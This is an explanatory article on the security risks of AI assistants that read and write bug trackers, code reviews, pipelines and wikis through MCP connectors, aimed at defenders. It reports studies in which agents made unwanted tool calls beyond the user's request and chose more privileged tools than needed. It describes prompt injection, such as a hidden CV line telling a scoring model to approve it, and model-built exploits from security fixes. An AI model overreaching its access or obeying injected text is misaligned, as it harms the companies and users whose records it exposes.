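# What AI assistants can learn from engineering records: work items, code review, build pipelines and architecture documentation as a security exposure

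## Engineering records and the assistants that read them

Engineering records are the notes, discussions, logs and documents that a company produces as it builds and runs software. Most of them are kept in four kinds of system. A planning tool lists bugs, requested features, tasks and incidents. A code review tool holds proposed changes to the code and colleagues' comments on them. A build pipeline, the chain of automated steps that builds, tests and deploys the software, keeps its own settings and a log of every run. A documentation system holds diagrams, design decisions and runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for operating or repairing a service. For each kind of information, a company usually picks one of these as its system of record, the system whose copy is treated as correct when two copies differ.

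AI assistants can now read work items, code reviews, build pipelines and architecture documentation, and often write to them. An assistant here is a language model that can use other software to look up or change information. The engineering records describe where a company's software is weak, who may change it and what it connects to. It therefore matters for security who can see these records through an assistant and who can influence the assistant while it works.

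### One change, from bug report to deployment

The sample data that Microsoft uses to explain Azure DevOps, its suite of development tools, includes a bug that crashes a sign-in page in Safari on phones. Suppose a tester finds this bug and opens a work item, the general name for an entry in a planning tool. According to Microsoft's documentation, the bug form has fields for system details, the build in which the bug was found and, later, the build that contains the fix. People use the discussion section below these fields to bring in colleagues by name and debate the cause.

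A developer then starts a branch from the work item, creating a separate line of the code to work on. Each saved change, or commit, carries a short message. When the fix is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. It includes a description and a discussion, and others review it before the merge. The pull request records who approved the change and what reviewers objected to, and it may also record problems they agreed to leave for later. Teams can set Azure DevOps to block any pull request that has no work item attached, and to close a bug automatically when a commit message contains "Fixes" and the bug's number.

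In an example from Microsoft's *What is Azure DevOps?*, every commit starts an automatic pipeline run that builds a web application, tests it, packages it and deploys it to a staging environment, a copy of the live system used to try out releases. A person may have to approve deployment to production. The run produces test results, logs and a history of which version was deployed where. To access the systems it deploys to, the pipeline also needs secrets, which are passwords, keys and tokens.

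If the fix changes how sign-in works, somebody should update the design page or the runbook. By then Azure DevOps has linked the bug to its branch, commits, pull request, builds and release, creating what Microsoft calls an "audit trail". An engineer, or anyone else with the same access, can start at any of these records and follow the links to all the others.

Other product families divide the work in much the same way, under different names.

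| Purpose | Atlassian | Azure DevOps | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Jira | Boards | Issues, Projects | Issues |
| Code review | Bitbucket | Repos | Pull requests | Merge requests |
| Build and deployment | Bitbucket Pipelines | Pipelines | Actions | CI/CD pipelines |
| Documentation | Confluence | Wiki | Wikis, files in the repository | Wiki, files in the repository |

Many companies mix them, with plans in Jira, say, and code on GitHub.

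### Why the records are so frank

People wrote these records for colleagues, and good engineering practice encouraged them to be candid. The clearest case is the postmortem, a written account of an incident's effects and causes, the response to it, and the work still needed to prevent a repeat. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, asks for a postmortem after any data loss and after downtime beyond a set threshold. The postmortem has to be blameless, which means it assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. The chapter argues that staff stop raising problems when companies punish people for mistakes.

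Google then shares the postmortem with the widest audience that could benefit, typically the larger engineering organisation, and files it in a repository of past incidents. Its postmortems never include information that might identify an end user. This protects customers but leaves the company's own weak points visible, because the purpose of a postmortem is to record causes and unfinished repairs.

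Documentation tools also tend toward open access. Atlassian's *Permissions best practices* recommends keeping Confluence as open as possible because "it's designed to be open by default". This is reasonable advice for a company that wants its staff to find things. But some of the protection probably came from the effort of searching, since an employee who was free to read ten thousand pages still had to know which one to open.

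### What an assistant does with them

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user has to carry them out, opening the document, creating the ticket and running the pipeline, while the model guesses at anything missing from its input. With tools, the user no longer has to do this. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text.

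That text goes into the context window, the limited amount of material a model can take into account at one time. The window also holds the user's question, the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. To save space, Atlassian's software presents only a few main tools at first and lets the assistant look up the rest when it needs them.

A connector is software that turns an assistant's requests into calls to Jira or GitHub. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, and engineers call these MCP servers.

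In an example from Microsoft, a developer preparing for a standup, the short daily meeting where a team reports progress, asks an assistant what they have finished, what they are working on and what has stalled. The request becomes a database query for that person's work items, newest changes first. The query returns six entries, which the model sorts into a summary. The summary includes a payment feature that has waited five days for the security team's approval, along with a suggestion to follow up with a named colleague on that team.

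In a second example from the same documentation, about code review, the developer asks what a pull request means for the business. The connector fetches the change, which touches eight files, and two linked work items. The answer covers the code, but it also includes the share of premium customers with slow settings pages and the company's user retention target for that quarter. The developer didn't ask for those figures specifically, but the answer included them because someone had previously linked the records.

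Microsoft also says that project information never leaves the network with this connector, which runs on the developer's side. That can only be true of the connector itself. When Microsoft first released it in 2025, the company said it put work items and pull requests "into the prompts sent to the LLM", the large language model. If that model runs in another company's data centre, the records go there too.

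Teams accept this because the assistants are useful. DORA's *AI-accessible internal data*, guidance from a Google research programme on software delivery, reports that access to internal data is a "statistically significant multiplier" of AI's benefit to individual effectiveness and code quality. The programme measured this access by asking people about it, so the finding is an association in survey answers, not an experimental result. The effect is still plausible, because much of what a newcomer needs is "tribal knowledge", known to a few senior people and scattered over old tickets, and an assistant can turn it into an answer in seconds. GitHub (2026) lists similar uses for its own connector, including sorting incoming bugs and working out why a build failed.

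Use of AI agents, assistants that carry out several steps by themselves, has grown quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, found that 59% used agents at work, compared with 31% in the company's 2025 survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The two surveys may not have reached the same sort of people, and the figures don't show how many of those agents could read a company's tracker or wiki. Most respondents (63%) rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own.

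The connectors have moved from trial to general release within the year. Atlassian's, for Jira and Confluence, became generally available in February 2026, when Atlassian said that nearly 40% of its monthly active users were enterprise customers. It has since added code, pull requests and pipelines in Bitbucket. Microsoft's hosted connector for Azure DevOps followed in August. According to Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026), Claude and ChatGPT cannot yet sign in to it, so their users have to keep using the local version.

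Some organisations are limiting assistants' access to engineering records. Defra, the British environment department, tells its staff in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that it is trialling assistant access to Jira, GitHub, Confluence and Azure DevOps only on designated projects and has not approved it for general use.

### Confidentiality, integrity and prompt injection

The security of these records depends on their confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that only the people and programs entitled to a record can read it. A bug report on an unrepaired fault in a sign-in page helps the developer who has to fix it, but it is just as useful to someone who wants to break in. Integrity means that records, and the code they govern, change only in ways the company has authorised. For example, a bug should be closed only if somebody fixed it, and an approval should come from the person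 named on it.

Assistants now write engineering records as well as read them, which creates a risk to the records' integrity that gets less attention than leaks. Since February 2026, when the feature was in open beta, teams have been able to assign Jira tasks to agents as they would to staff. TechInformed reports that approved updates from agents go into the same work item history as those from people. Auditors and anyone else who later uses that history are therefore relying partly on what a model wrote.

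Both properties can fail through prompt injection, in which somebody places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives inside material that the assistant fetched for a task, such as a bug report. It works because the user's request, the developer's rules and the fetched report all reach the model as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*: a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment system that scores CVs to approve it. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, until engineers found a way to pass commands and data separately. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control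 Path Insecurity* that the telephone network could be attacked by whistling into a phone until it carried control signals and voices on different channels, which became standard in the 1980s. Language models have no separate channel for instructions, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully cure the problem.

### Four routes to harm

Prompt injection is only one way for things to go wrong. It helps to distinguish four routes, because a defence that blocks one can leave the others open.

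An outsider without a company account can steer the assistant by writing text that it reads, such as an issue on a public project or a customer complaint that becomes a ticket. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone tricks it into using legitimate authority that they lack themselves. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. That worst case is more serious now that Atlassian lets an assistant create commits and open pull requests through the same connection that reads Jira and Confluence.

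An insider can get information from an assistant without tricking it, because answering employees' questions is what it was built to do. Atlassian offers "find the latest incident postmortem for checkout failures" as a sample request. The answer would help an engineer during an outage, but it would also help an employee with a grudge or a thief using an employee's login. Old mistakes in permissions matter more when searching is this easy. An Atlassian employee explained on the company's forum that a Confluence space, a group of pages, could allow anonymous access even after administrators had turned it off for the whole site. The public could not get in, but every logged-in user could read the space. An update now lets administrators close that gap. Until they do, an assistant working with an ordinary employee's permissions could also find those pages.

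The assistant can also leak information by mistake, without an attacker. It might copy a detail from a restricted page into a summary for a wide audience, or repeat a password pasted into a ticket years ago. DORA lists exposing sensitive information or secrets as a risk when a company connects internal data without enforcing access controls. Defra tells its trial projects to remove secrets, keep confidential material away from the assistant, and have a person check every tool call before it runs. These precautions are sensible, though they give up some of the benefit of the connection.

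Finally, the access layer, which consists of the connector and the identity and permission checks around it, may have a flaw. If it fails, records can reach the wrong person even when the user is honest and the model behaves correctly. Atlassian states that its connector never grants access beyond what the user already has, but this holds only as long as the connector's code is correct. Some companies weaken the layer by choosing to connect the assistant through one powerful service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. DORA says never to do this and to have the assistant retrieve data with the user's own credentials instead. With a shared account, every request reaches Jira or Confluence under the same identity, so the connector alone has to determine what each user may read.

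## How an assistant gets access: connectors, tokens and permissions

A language model reaches Jira or Azure DevOps through a connector, since it has no account of its own. The connector presents a token, a credential that lets software act in a system under a particular identity. What the assistant can see or change depends on that identity and the connector's settings, however capable the model is.

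### One request, step by step

A request passes through three pieces of software, which *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the host, the client and the server. The host is the application the user talks to, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor. The client is the part of the host that manages the connection. The server is the connector, which runs either on the user's machine or as a service on the internet.

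In one of Microsoft's examples, a developer asks an assistant to prioritise a project's backlog for three developers in a two-week sprint, a fixed period of planned work. The host sends the question to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model picks a tool and writes a request for the backlog items, ordered by priority. The client passes this request to the connector, which uses the developer's credentials to call Azure DevOps through its API, the interface it offers to other software.

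Azure DevOps returns nine items with their point estimates and dependencies, plus figures on how much work the team usually completes. The host puts this text into the model's context window. The model then writes a plan that recommends six items and defers three.

Azure DevOps checks the developer's permissions when it answers the call. After that, the records are text in the assistant's context window, usually with no label showing who else may read them. If the developer asks the assistant to post the plan on a wiki page, the wiki checks whether the developer may write there, but not whether the page's readers may see the nine items.

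The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so each request is now independent and carries its own protocol version and list of client capabilities. Clients should also identify themselves in each request. This could help someone reading the logs, although a self-reported name is weak evidence of which client sent the request.

### Text that people do not see

A person checking an assistant's work will probably open the record in a browser, which may not display all the text that the API returns. On GitHub, for example, the web page hides HTML comments in an issue description, but the API returns the description exactly as the author typed it.

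In Jira, an assistant can also read data that the normal view leaves out. Atlassian's *Supported tools* lists a tool that reads "entity properties", small pieces of data that apps store on a work item or comment. A second tool writes them, so an assistant could also leave text where colleagues are unlikely to notice it.

Other text is visible to people only if they look for it. The same catalogue has tools that retrieve a work item's change history, any earlier version of a Confluence page and the differences between two versions. If someone pasted a password into a page and later deleted it, the old version still contains it. Few colleagues would ever open that version, but an assistant can fetch it with one call.

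### Whose identity the assistant uses

Companies mostly choose between three kinds of identity for an assistant. The first is a delegated login through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give software limited access without sharing a password. The user signs in on the vendor's page and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The second is a personal API token, a string that a user creates in their account settings and pastes into a configuration file. The third is an identity that belongs to a program, which can be a service account with a key generated by an administrator, or a temporary workflow token that a build pipeline issues for a single run.

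| Credential | What it can reach | How long it typically lasts | Who appears to have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth login | What the user may access, within the approved scopes | About an hour, but the host can often renew it for weeks or longer | The user |
| Personal API token | What the user may access, within the token's scopes | Until its expiry date, often months away, or until someone revokes it | The user |
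| Service account key | Whatever the administrator granted | Until it expires or someone replaces it | The service account |
| Workflow token | What the pipeline's settings allow | One run | A bot account |

None of these methods fully shows who did what. With a delegated login or a personal token, a comment that the model wrote can look like the developer's own. With a service account, the name shows that a program acted but not who asked it to. A separate identity for each agent would help. Microsoft listed support for one, AgentId, as "coming soon" during the public preview of its hosted connector.

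Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* recommends OAuth whenever a person is present. It recommends API tokens only for bots, pipelines and other software that runs unattended, because nobody is there to click through a consent screen. Microsoft recommends an API token for the same reason when customers connect Azure SRE Agent, its service for investigating outages, to Jira and Confluence.

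Atlassian's customers can choose which AI tools may connect, but that list applies only to tools that use OAuth, not to those that log in with an API token. For this reason, Atlassian left token login off by default when it introduced the feature, and an administrator has to turn it on. As of June 2026, Atlassian offered its Bitbucket tools only through API tokens, so organisations that wanted them had to allow token login. By November the Bitbucket tools also worked with OAuth, so an organisation that allowed token login only for Bitbucket may no longer need it.

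### Reach and excess reach

An assistant's reach is everything it could read or change with its identity, its loaded tools and the policies in force. It helps to picture this as a set of possible actions, such as reading a particular bug or editing a particular runbook. An action is within reach only if the identity has permission for it, a loaded tool can perform it and no policy blocks it. In the notation of sets, where ∩ means "what these have in common":

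reach = identity permissions ∩ loaded tools ∩ policy

Excess reach is what remains after subtracting the actions that the task needs:

excess reach = reach − task needs

Atlassian's support article *Rovo MCP Server only returns Teamwork Graph tools when using API Token* describes a case where an assistant could do less than its account's permissions allowed. The service account had the product access it needed, but the assistant found only two or three tools and none of the expected ones for Jira and Confluence. The connector had filtered out the rest because the token lacked the right scopes.

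An assistant with several connectors has the combined access of all of them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains all of that access. Access also tends to grow over time, because new features need more scopes and nobody removes the old ones when a feature is dropped.

Microsoft sorts the tools in its hosted Azure DevOps connector into six groups. A few core tools, which list projects and teams, are always on.

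| Group | What an assistant can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Work items | Bugs and tasks, their comments and past revisions | Create, edit and link items, including in batches |
| Repositories | Files, commits and review comments | Open a pull request, change its reviewers, vote on it |
| Pipelines | Build logs and the files a build produced | Create or start a pipeline |
| Wiki | Pages and search results | Create or rewrite a page |
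| Sprint planning | Schedules and team capacity | Create sprints and assign them to teams |
| Test plans | Test cases and results | Create and edit tests |

The default in the preview documentation is "all", which loads every group of tools, including 28 tools that can change something. A developer can add a line to the configuration file to load only the groups they want or only read-only tools. But the sample configuration that Microsoft published at general release in August contains only the connector's address, so anyone who copies it unchanged gets the default. Of these tools, I expect teams to overlook the one that votes on pull requests.

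 It matters because a team that requires one approval may count a vote cast by an assistant as the developer's own.

### What Atlassian checks before a call

Atlassian's connector has comparable tools, including ones that approve and merge pull requests in Bitbucket. The groups of tools that delete Jira records or manage Jira's settings are off until an administrator enables them.

Atlassian checks several conditions before it allows a call. If the AI tool uses OAuth, its domain must be on the organisation's allowed list. The call must use a login method the organisation permits and, if the organisation restricts network addresses, come from an approved one. If the organisation has a policy on which external Atlassian sites its staff may use, the connector enforces that too. The user's normal permissions then apply.

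The address check is weaker for assistants that run in an AI company's data centre. Some of them send requests from that company's addresses, which the customer has to approve before the assistant will work. A request from an approved address then no longer shows that the user is on the office network.

These conditions cover who is connecting, from where and to which site, but not whether the task needs the record. A fully authorised assistant can therefore still have access to much more than its task needs.

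### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer can read and edit everything in six projects, each with 1,000 work items and 200 wiki pages. The developer asks an assistant to summarise the 40 open bugs in one of them. This example uses invented numbers and counts only reads and edits of individual work items and wiki pages.

| Set-up | Reach | Task needs | Excess reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work item and wiki tools | 14,400 | 40 | 14,360 |
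| Work item tools only | 12,000 | 40 | 11,960 |
| Work item tools, read-only | 6,000 | 40 | 5,960 |
| The same, with access to one project | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |

Read-only tools protect the integrity of the records by preventing edits, but they don't protect the confidentiality of the other five projects. Azure DevOps's tool groups don't either, because they divide records by kind rather than by project. The last row requires an identity that can see only one project, or a policy with the same effect.

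A count like this gives every record equal weight, but one unfixed security bug among the remaining 960 could matter more than thousands of requests for new button colours.

### Whether agents use what they do not need

Excess access is more of a concern because experiments suggest that agents often use it. In *OverAct* (2026), people judged 340 tool calls that went beyond the user's literal request, taken from 100 agent runs. They considered 71.2% of the calls unwanted and 11.8% wanted, and were neutral about the rest. Unwanted calls aren't necessarily harmful, and most of the extra calls only fetched more information on a related subject. In a tracker full of linked records, though, related information could include a restricted incident or a customer's complaint.

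Agents also tend to pick more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a tool with fewer privileges was enough, and most sometimes chose a more powerful one. Many did so more often after a tool call failed. An ordinary fault, such as repeated connector timeouts, might therefore lead an agent to use access it otherwise wouldn't.

Training can make an assistant less likely to exceed the authority a task requires. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) defined in advance what authority was sufficient for each task, then trained a small model to stay within it. On 500 tasks held back from training, the version they selected exceeded its authority in 0.79% of cases, down from 4.56%, and the share of runs completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. However, the training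 did not reduce the model's access, so someone who managed to steer it would still have every permission its token carried.

### When the access layer fails

Connectors can also malfunction, as one from Asana, which makes a planning tool, did in 2025. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), the bug responsible seems to have been there from the connector's release on 1 May. Asana found it on 4 June, took the connector offline and notified customers on 16 June.

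SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) attributes the Asana data exposure to incomplete access control, which let users retrieve data from other customers' accounts, limited to the types of data they had permission to see. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* (2025) reports that roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected, and that project details, discussions and uploaded files could have leaked.

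UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana still asked customers to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs. That is awkward when an assistant retrieved the data, because its summary may not show which company's tasks went into it.

In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in its own software, both listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The first, CVE-2026-32211, scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. *Azure MCP Server Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to missing authentication, which allowed an attacker to obtain information over the network without logging in. Microsoft staff found the flaw, and the company reported no exploitation.

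Microsoft's entry for this flaw lists Azure Web Apps, a hosting service, as the affected product. Microsoft had already fixed the problem on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. The entry does not support Onyekwere's (2026) claims in *CVE-2026-32211* that the flaw was in the Azure DevOps connector and that no patch was available. The Azure MCP Server, which gives assistants access to Azure's cloud services, is a different product from the Azure DevOps connector.

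The second flaw, CVE-2026-32173, affected Azure SRE Agent and had a severity score of 8.6. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes it to improper authentication in the gateway that carries the agent's messages. Network World (2026) reports that Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at Enclave AI, found that outsiders could watch the agent's activity in real time, including its exchanges with users. An agent that investigates outages handles logs, error messages and theories about what has broken. An eavesdropper could learn all of this without an account in any of the systems the agent was reading.

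Surveys of connectors on the open internet suggest that missing logins are common. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live connectors, of which 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open connectors they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one meant for internal use gave access to more than 5,000 business records, with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a more dangerous exposure: 687 instances of tools that advertised the ability to run commands on the server and required no login.

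A connector that requires a login can still be insecure if it handles the login badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 connectors that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. In 96.6% of them, the flaws involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new AI tool register itself without an administrator's help. Of the 119, 81 passed requests on to another service. Such a connector has to match each user to the right token for that service, and a mistake can give an attacker access to someone else's account.

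Claude and ChatGPT could not sign in to Microsoft's hosted connector in August because Microsoft had not yet enabled dynamic registration or a newer alternative. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 connectors but could not test 316 others because of strict enterprise access controls, so their sample may not be typical of the connectors large companies use.

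## What work items and code review reveal

Even a connector that works correctly can give an assistant a lot of sensitive material from a planning tool, because someone who reports a bug usually has to explain how to trigger it.

### A bug report, field by field

Suppose a customer of an invoicing service discovers that they can open another company's invoices. The support team creates a work item, and several people add details to it over the next few days. Most trackers have fields for this kind of information.

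| Field | What people enter | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The steps that open someone else's invoice | How to exploit the flaw |
| Attachments | A screenshot and a log file from the customer | Names, amounts and perhaps a login token that still works |
| Comments | A database password for a colleague, and a remark that the export page has the same problem | A way into the database, and a second flaw |
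| Links | The pull request with the fix, a similar bug from last year and a planned feature | Where the weak code is, and a product the company has not announced |
| Assignee | One engineer on the billing team | Whom to deceive or impersonate |
| Sprint and capacity | A fix due by the 26th, from an engineer who is away until the 14th | How long the flaw will probably stay open |
| Revision history | A lower severity rating after a manager objected, and the password that somebody later deleted | An argument about the risk, and the password |

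Developers often need the data that caused a fault in order to reproduce it, so real customers' details end up in bug reports. The tracker then contains some of the same data as the customer database, even if the company guards that database closely. Atlassian's *How redaction works* gives the example of a Jira work item with a bank account number in its description.

Staffing information is easy to overlook because it looks like routine scheduling. Microsoft's connector has a read-only tool that retrieves a team's capacity for a sprint, which in Azure DevOps means the hours each person can work and the days they have off. Over several sprints, these figures would show which teams are shrinking and which projects are getting more people. Other tools list a project's sprints and the work planned for each, which together give a rough release schedule that a competitor would find useful even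 if it contained no security bugs.

An assistant can search for interesting work items without reading every one. According to Microsoft's *Query work item history and discussion fields*, Azure DevOps automatically indexes titles, descriptions, reproduction steps and discussions for search. One of the sample queries finds reopened items that mention "stack traces". Developers would use this query to find stubborn bugs, but it could also show an attacker where the first repair failed.

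The connector can also run saved queries. If a security team has shared a query for its open vulnerabilities, one call returns all the results the user has permission to see. *Azure DevOps*, a catalogue from PolicyLayer, which sells controls for connectors, lists read-only tools that fetch security alerts and their details.

### Why deleted text survives

Trackers keep old text so that a company can check who changed what. Azure DevOps adds an entry to a work item's history each time someone saves the item, and nobody can alter that history. According to Microsoft's *Edit and Delete Discussion Comments on the Work Item*, the history tab also keeps a full trace of edited and deleted comments, because many customers need to audit their records. A deleted password therefore remains there, as it does in old versions of a Confluence page.

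Jira's customers have asked for a way to remove such text. *Ability to remove specific information from history Tab*, a feature request with 196 votes, notes that privacy law may require it. Atlassian turned the request down in November 2024 because the history is there for "audit and traceability". In another request, a customer complained that after they edited an API key out of a comment, it "just goes into the ticket history". An employee of a company that makes Jira apps contradicted this on Atlassian's community forum, writing that edited comments, unlike other fields, keep no history. A company that depends on either account should first test it by editing a dummy password out of a comment.

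Atlassian offers redaction, which deletes sensitive text and leaves a solid bar in its place. According to Atlassian's *What happens when data is redacted?*, customers need the Guard Premium plan to use it. Redaction covers a work item's fields, comments and history, but not sprint names, project descriptions or text from some third-party apps. Sometimes it cannot remove text from the history, in which case Atlassian advises cloning the work item and deleting the original.

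GitHub makes removal easier. According to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*, a comment's author or anyone with write access to the repository can delete an old version of the comment. Until then, anyone who can read the repository can also read the old version, which on a public project means everyone.

Completely deleting a leaked password from the tracker does not remove copies already sent in notification emails or included in an assistant's summaries, so the only dependable remedy is to change the password.

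### Secrets in trackers and chat tools

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the most recent figures on how often people paste secrets into these tools. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% involved secrets that appeared only outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, so a company that scans only its code would miss them. Another 68% involved secrets found only in code, and 4% involved secrets found in both.

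GitGuardian also rated incidents involving secrets outside code as critical more often, at 56.7% compared with 43.7% for those in code alone. Its summary describes this as 13% more likely, but the gap is 13 percentage points, or about 30% in relative terms. The company attributes the difference to people sharing credentials in a hurry while fixing an outage, whereas code usually goes through reviews and automated checks. It also suspects that many companies store secrets properly in a vault, but employees then paste them into a chat when a colleague needs one.

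GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, including in trackers and chat tools, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks. It also calculates the severity ratings itself, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 85 or more counts as critical. The methodology describes in detail how the company monitors public GitHub, but it doesn't give the number of companies behind the 28% figure or separate figures for Jira and Slack.

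The incidents outside code presumably come from customers who connected those tools to the scanner. Customers who scan only their code would lower the 28% figure, while those who bought the wider scan because they already had a problem would raise it. The figure is good evidence that secrets outside code are common, but a poor estimate of how many a typical company has in its tracker.

Many companies are also slow to change a secret after it leaks. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Those credentials were in public code, where anyone could have found them. Companies may well be even slower to replace a password in an old ticket that they believe only their own staff can see. Build logs also contain secrets, though these secrets usually get there automatically.

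### What reviewers write down

A reviewer might write in a pull request that a new page doesn't check which account made the request, and then agree to let the team fix it in the next release. An attacker who read that comment would learn where the weak code is, what is wrong with it and that the team merged it anyway, without having to read through much of the code.

Microsoft's connector can list the comment threads on a pull request and retrieve the comments in each. It can also look up the pull requests that contain a particular commit, so an assistant that starts from a suspicious line of code can find the discussion about it.

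Approval records show how a company controls changes to its code. An assistant could work out from a few hundred pull requests who approves changes to the payment system and who tends to approve them within minutes. Many GitHub repositories also contain a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for each part of the code. Someone trying to get a harmful change through review could use this information to choose which reviewers to ask and which to avoid.

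The records can also show which checks a team skips. In Azure DevOps, people with a special permission can merge a pull request that doesn't meet the rules and give a reason. These exceptions are useful to an auditor, but an attacker can also use them to learn which teams bypass the rules when a deadline is close and who can do it.

Security fixes are a particular problem because they enter the repository before users receive them. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The median fix was public in Mozilla's source code 19 days before the release that contained it. Mozilla had restricted the bug reports, but anyone could compare the old and new code.

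A company with private code has the same gap between fixing a flaw and releasing the fix, but only its staff and their AI assistants can see the fix. Developers sometimes give a security fix a vague description to avoid drawing attention to it. A colleague who skims a list of changes may then miss the fix, but a model can read every changed line.

### Two stolen bug databases

Attackers have stolen bug reports from at least two large software makers. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, keeps most of its bug tracker, Bugzilla, open to the public but restricts reports on security flaws to privileged users. In 2015 it disclosed that an attacker had broken into a privileged user's account. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), the user had apparently reused the password on another website, which was then breached. Mozilla confirmed unauthorised access from September 2014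 and found some signs of it from September 2013.

The attacker read 185 non-public bugs. Of these, 110 were confidential for reasons other than software security, such as proprietary information, and 22 were minor security issues. The remaining 53 were severe vulnerabilities, but Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of them, so those reports were probably of little use against anyone with an up-to-date browser.

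That left ten severe flaws that still worked when the attacker read about them. Mozilla fixed two in less than a week and five within 36 days, but the last three stayed open for another 131, 157 and 335 days. Someone used one of the flaws fixed within 36 days to collect private data from the computers of people visiting a Russian news site. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine.

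The attacker seems to have known what to look for, and a few searches of the bug tracker were enough to find suitable flaws. According to *The right fix*, an account by the Mozilla engineer bholley, the attacker searched Bugzilla for confused deputy bugs, which in a browser let a web page misuse more privileged code. Mozilla was then finishing a project to eliminate this class of bug.

Mozilla then required everyone with access to security bugs to change their password and use two-factor authentication. It also reduced the number of privileged users and what each could do. Because Bugzilla logged each access, Mozilla could tell exactly which bugs the attacker had read and when. A similar investigation would be harder if an assistant had retrieved the bugs through a shared service account.

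Much less is known about the theft from Microsoft, which never announced it. *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* (Menn, 2017), a Reuters investigation, is based on separate interviews with five former employees. They said a skilled hacking group had broken into an internal database describing critical, unfixed vulnerabilities in Windows and other products. Access required little more than a password. The group had got into several technology companies by exploiting a flaw in Java on employees' Mac computers.

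The former employees thought that, within months, Microsoft had fixed the flaws exposed by the theft. Accounts differ on what the thieves did with them in the meantime. Microsoft compared the dates of later attacks on other organisations with the dates when flaws entered the database and when it released patches. The former employees said the study found that attackers had used some of the same bugs but could have learned about them elsewhere.

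Three of the five said the study had too little data to rule out a connection. Microsoft had relied on automatic crash reports to detect attacks, and sophisticated attacks often don't cause a crash. Afterwards, Microsoft separated the database from the corporate network and required two forms of authentication. A company that now connects its tracker to an assistant may be undoing that separation, at least for the bugs the assistant can read.

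### How AI shortens the safe period

A stolen bug report is useful to an attacker only if they can build a working exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw, before users have the fix. As a rough formula:

time left to attack = time until users have the fix − time to build an exploit

Mozilla's ten unfixed bugs show how much the time needed to build an exploit matters. The table compares an exploit that takes 30 days to build with one that takes half a day. It counts from the day the attacker read the report to the day Mozilla released the fix, although many users install updates later.

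| Bugs | Days until the fix | Days left after a 30-day build | Days left after a half-day build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 7 | None | Up to 6.5 |
| 5 | 7 to 36 | 6 at most | 6.5 to 35.5 |
| 1 | 131 | 101 | 130.5 |
| 1 | 157 | 127 | 156.5 |
| 1 | 335 | 305 | 334.5 |

Thirty days is a reasonable figure for the past. Xiao and colleagues cite the security company Mandiant's 2020 analysis, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit after a patch came out. Some attackers were faster, as the attack on Firefox users suggests. But for most of the ten bugs, a company that fixed them within a few weeks had a fair chance of doing so before attackers could exploit them.

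The half-day figure comes from the experiment Xiao and colleagues ran at Anthropic with the 18 Firefox fixes. They gave each model the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and two versions of the JavaScript engine, one with the flaw and one without. The models had no access to the internet or the restricted bug report. Each model first had to write a short program that crashed only the flawed version. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, did this for 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes.

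In the second stage, the models tried to turn the crashing program into an exploit that could read a protected file. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a model on general release, produced two with its safeguards turned off. The tests used the JavaScript engine alone, so an attack on the full browser would normally need a second flaw to get past its other defences. The models also failed on many of the fixes, so developing an exploit within half a day is realistic only for some bugs.

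The second stage is probably more relevant to a company worried about its tracker. A good bug report often includes a program or steps that reproduce the fault, so a reader can skip most of the first stage, which Xiao and colleagues describe as one of the hardest parts of building an exploit. They did not test a model that had the bug report, but such a model would presumably have done at least as well.

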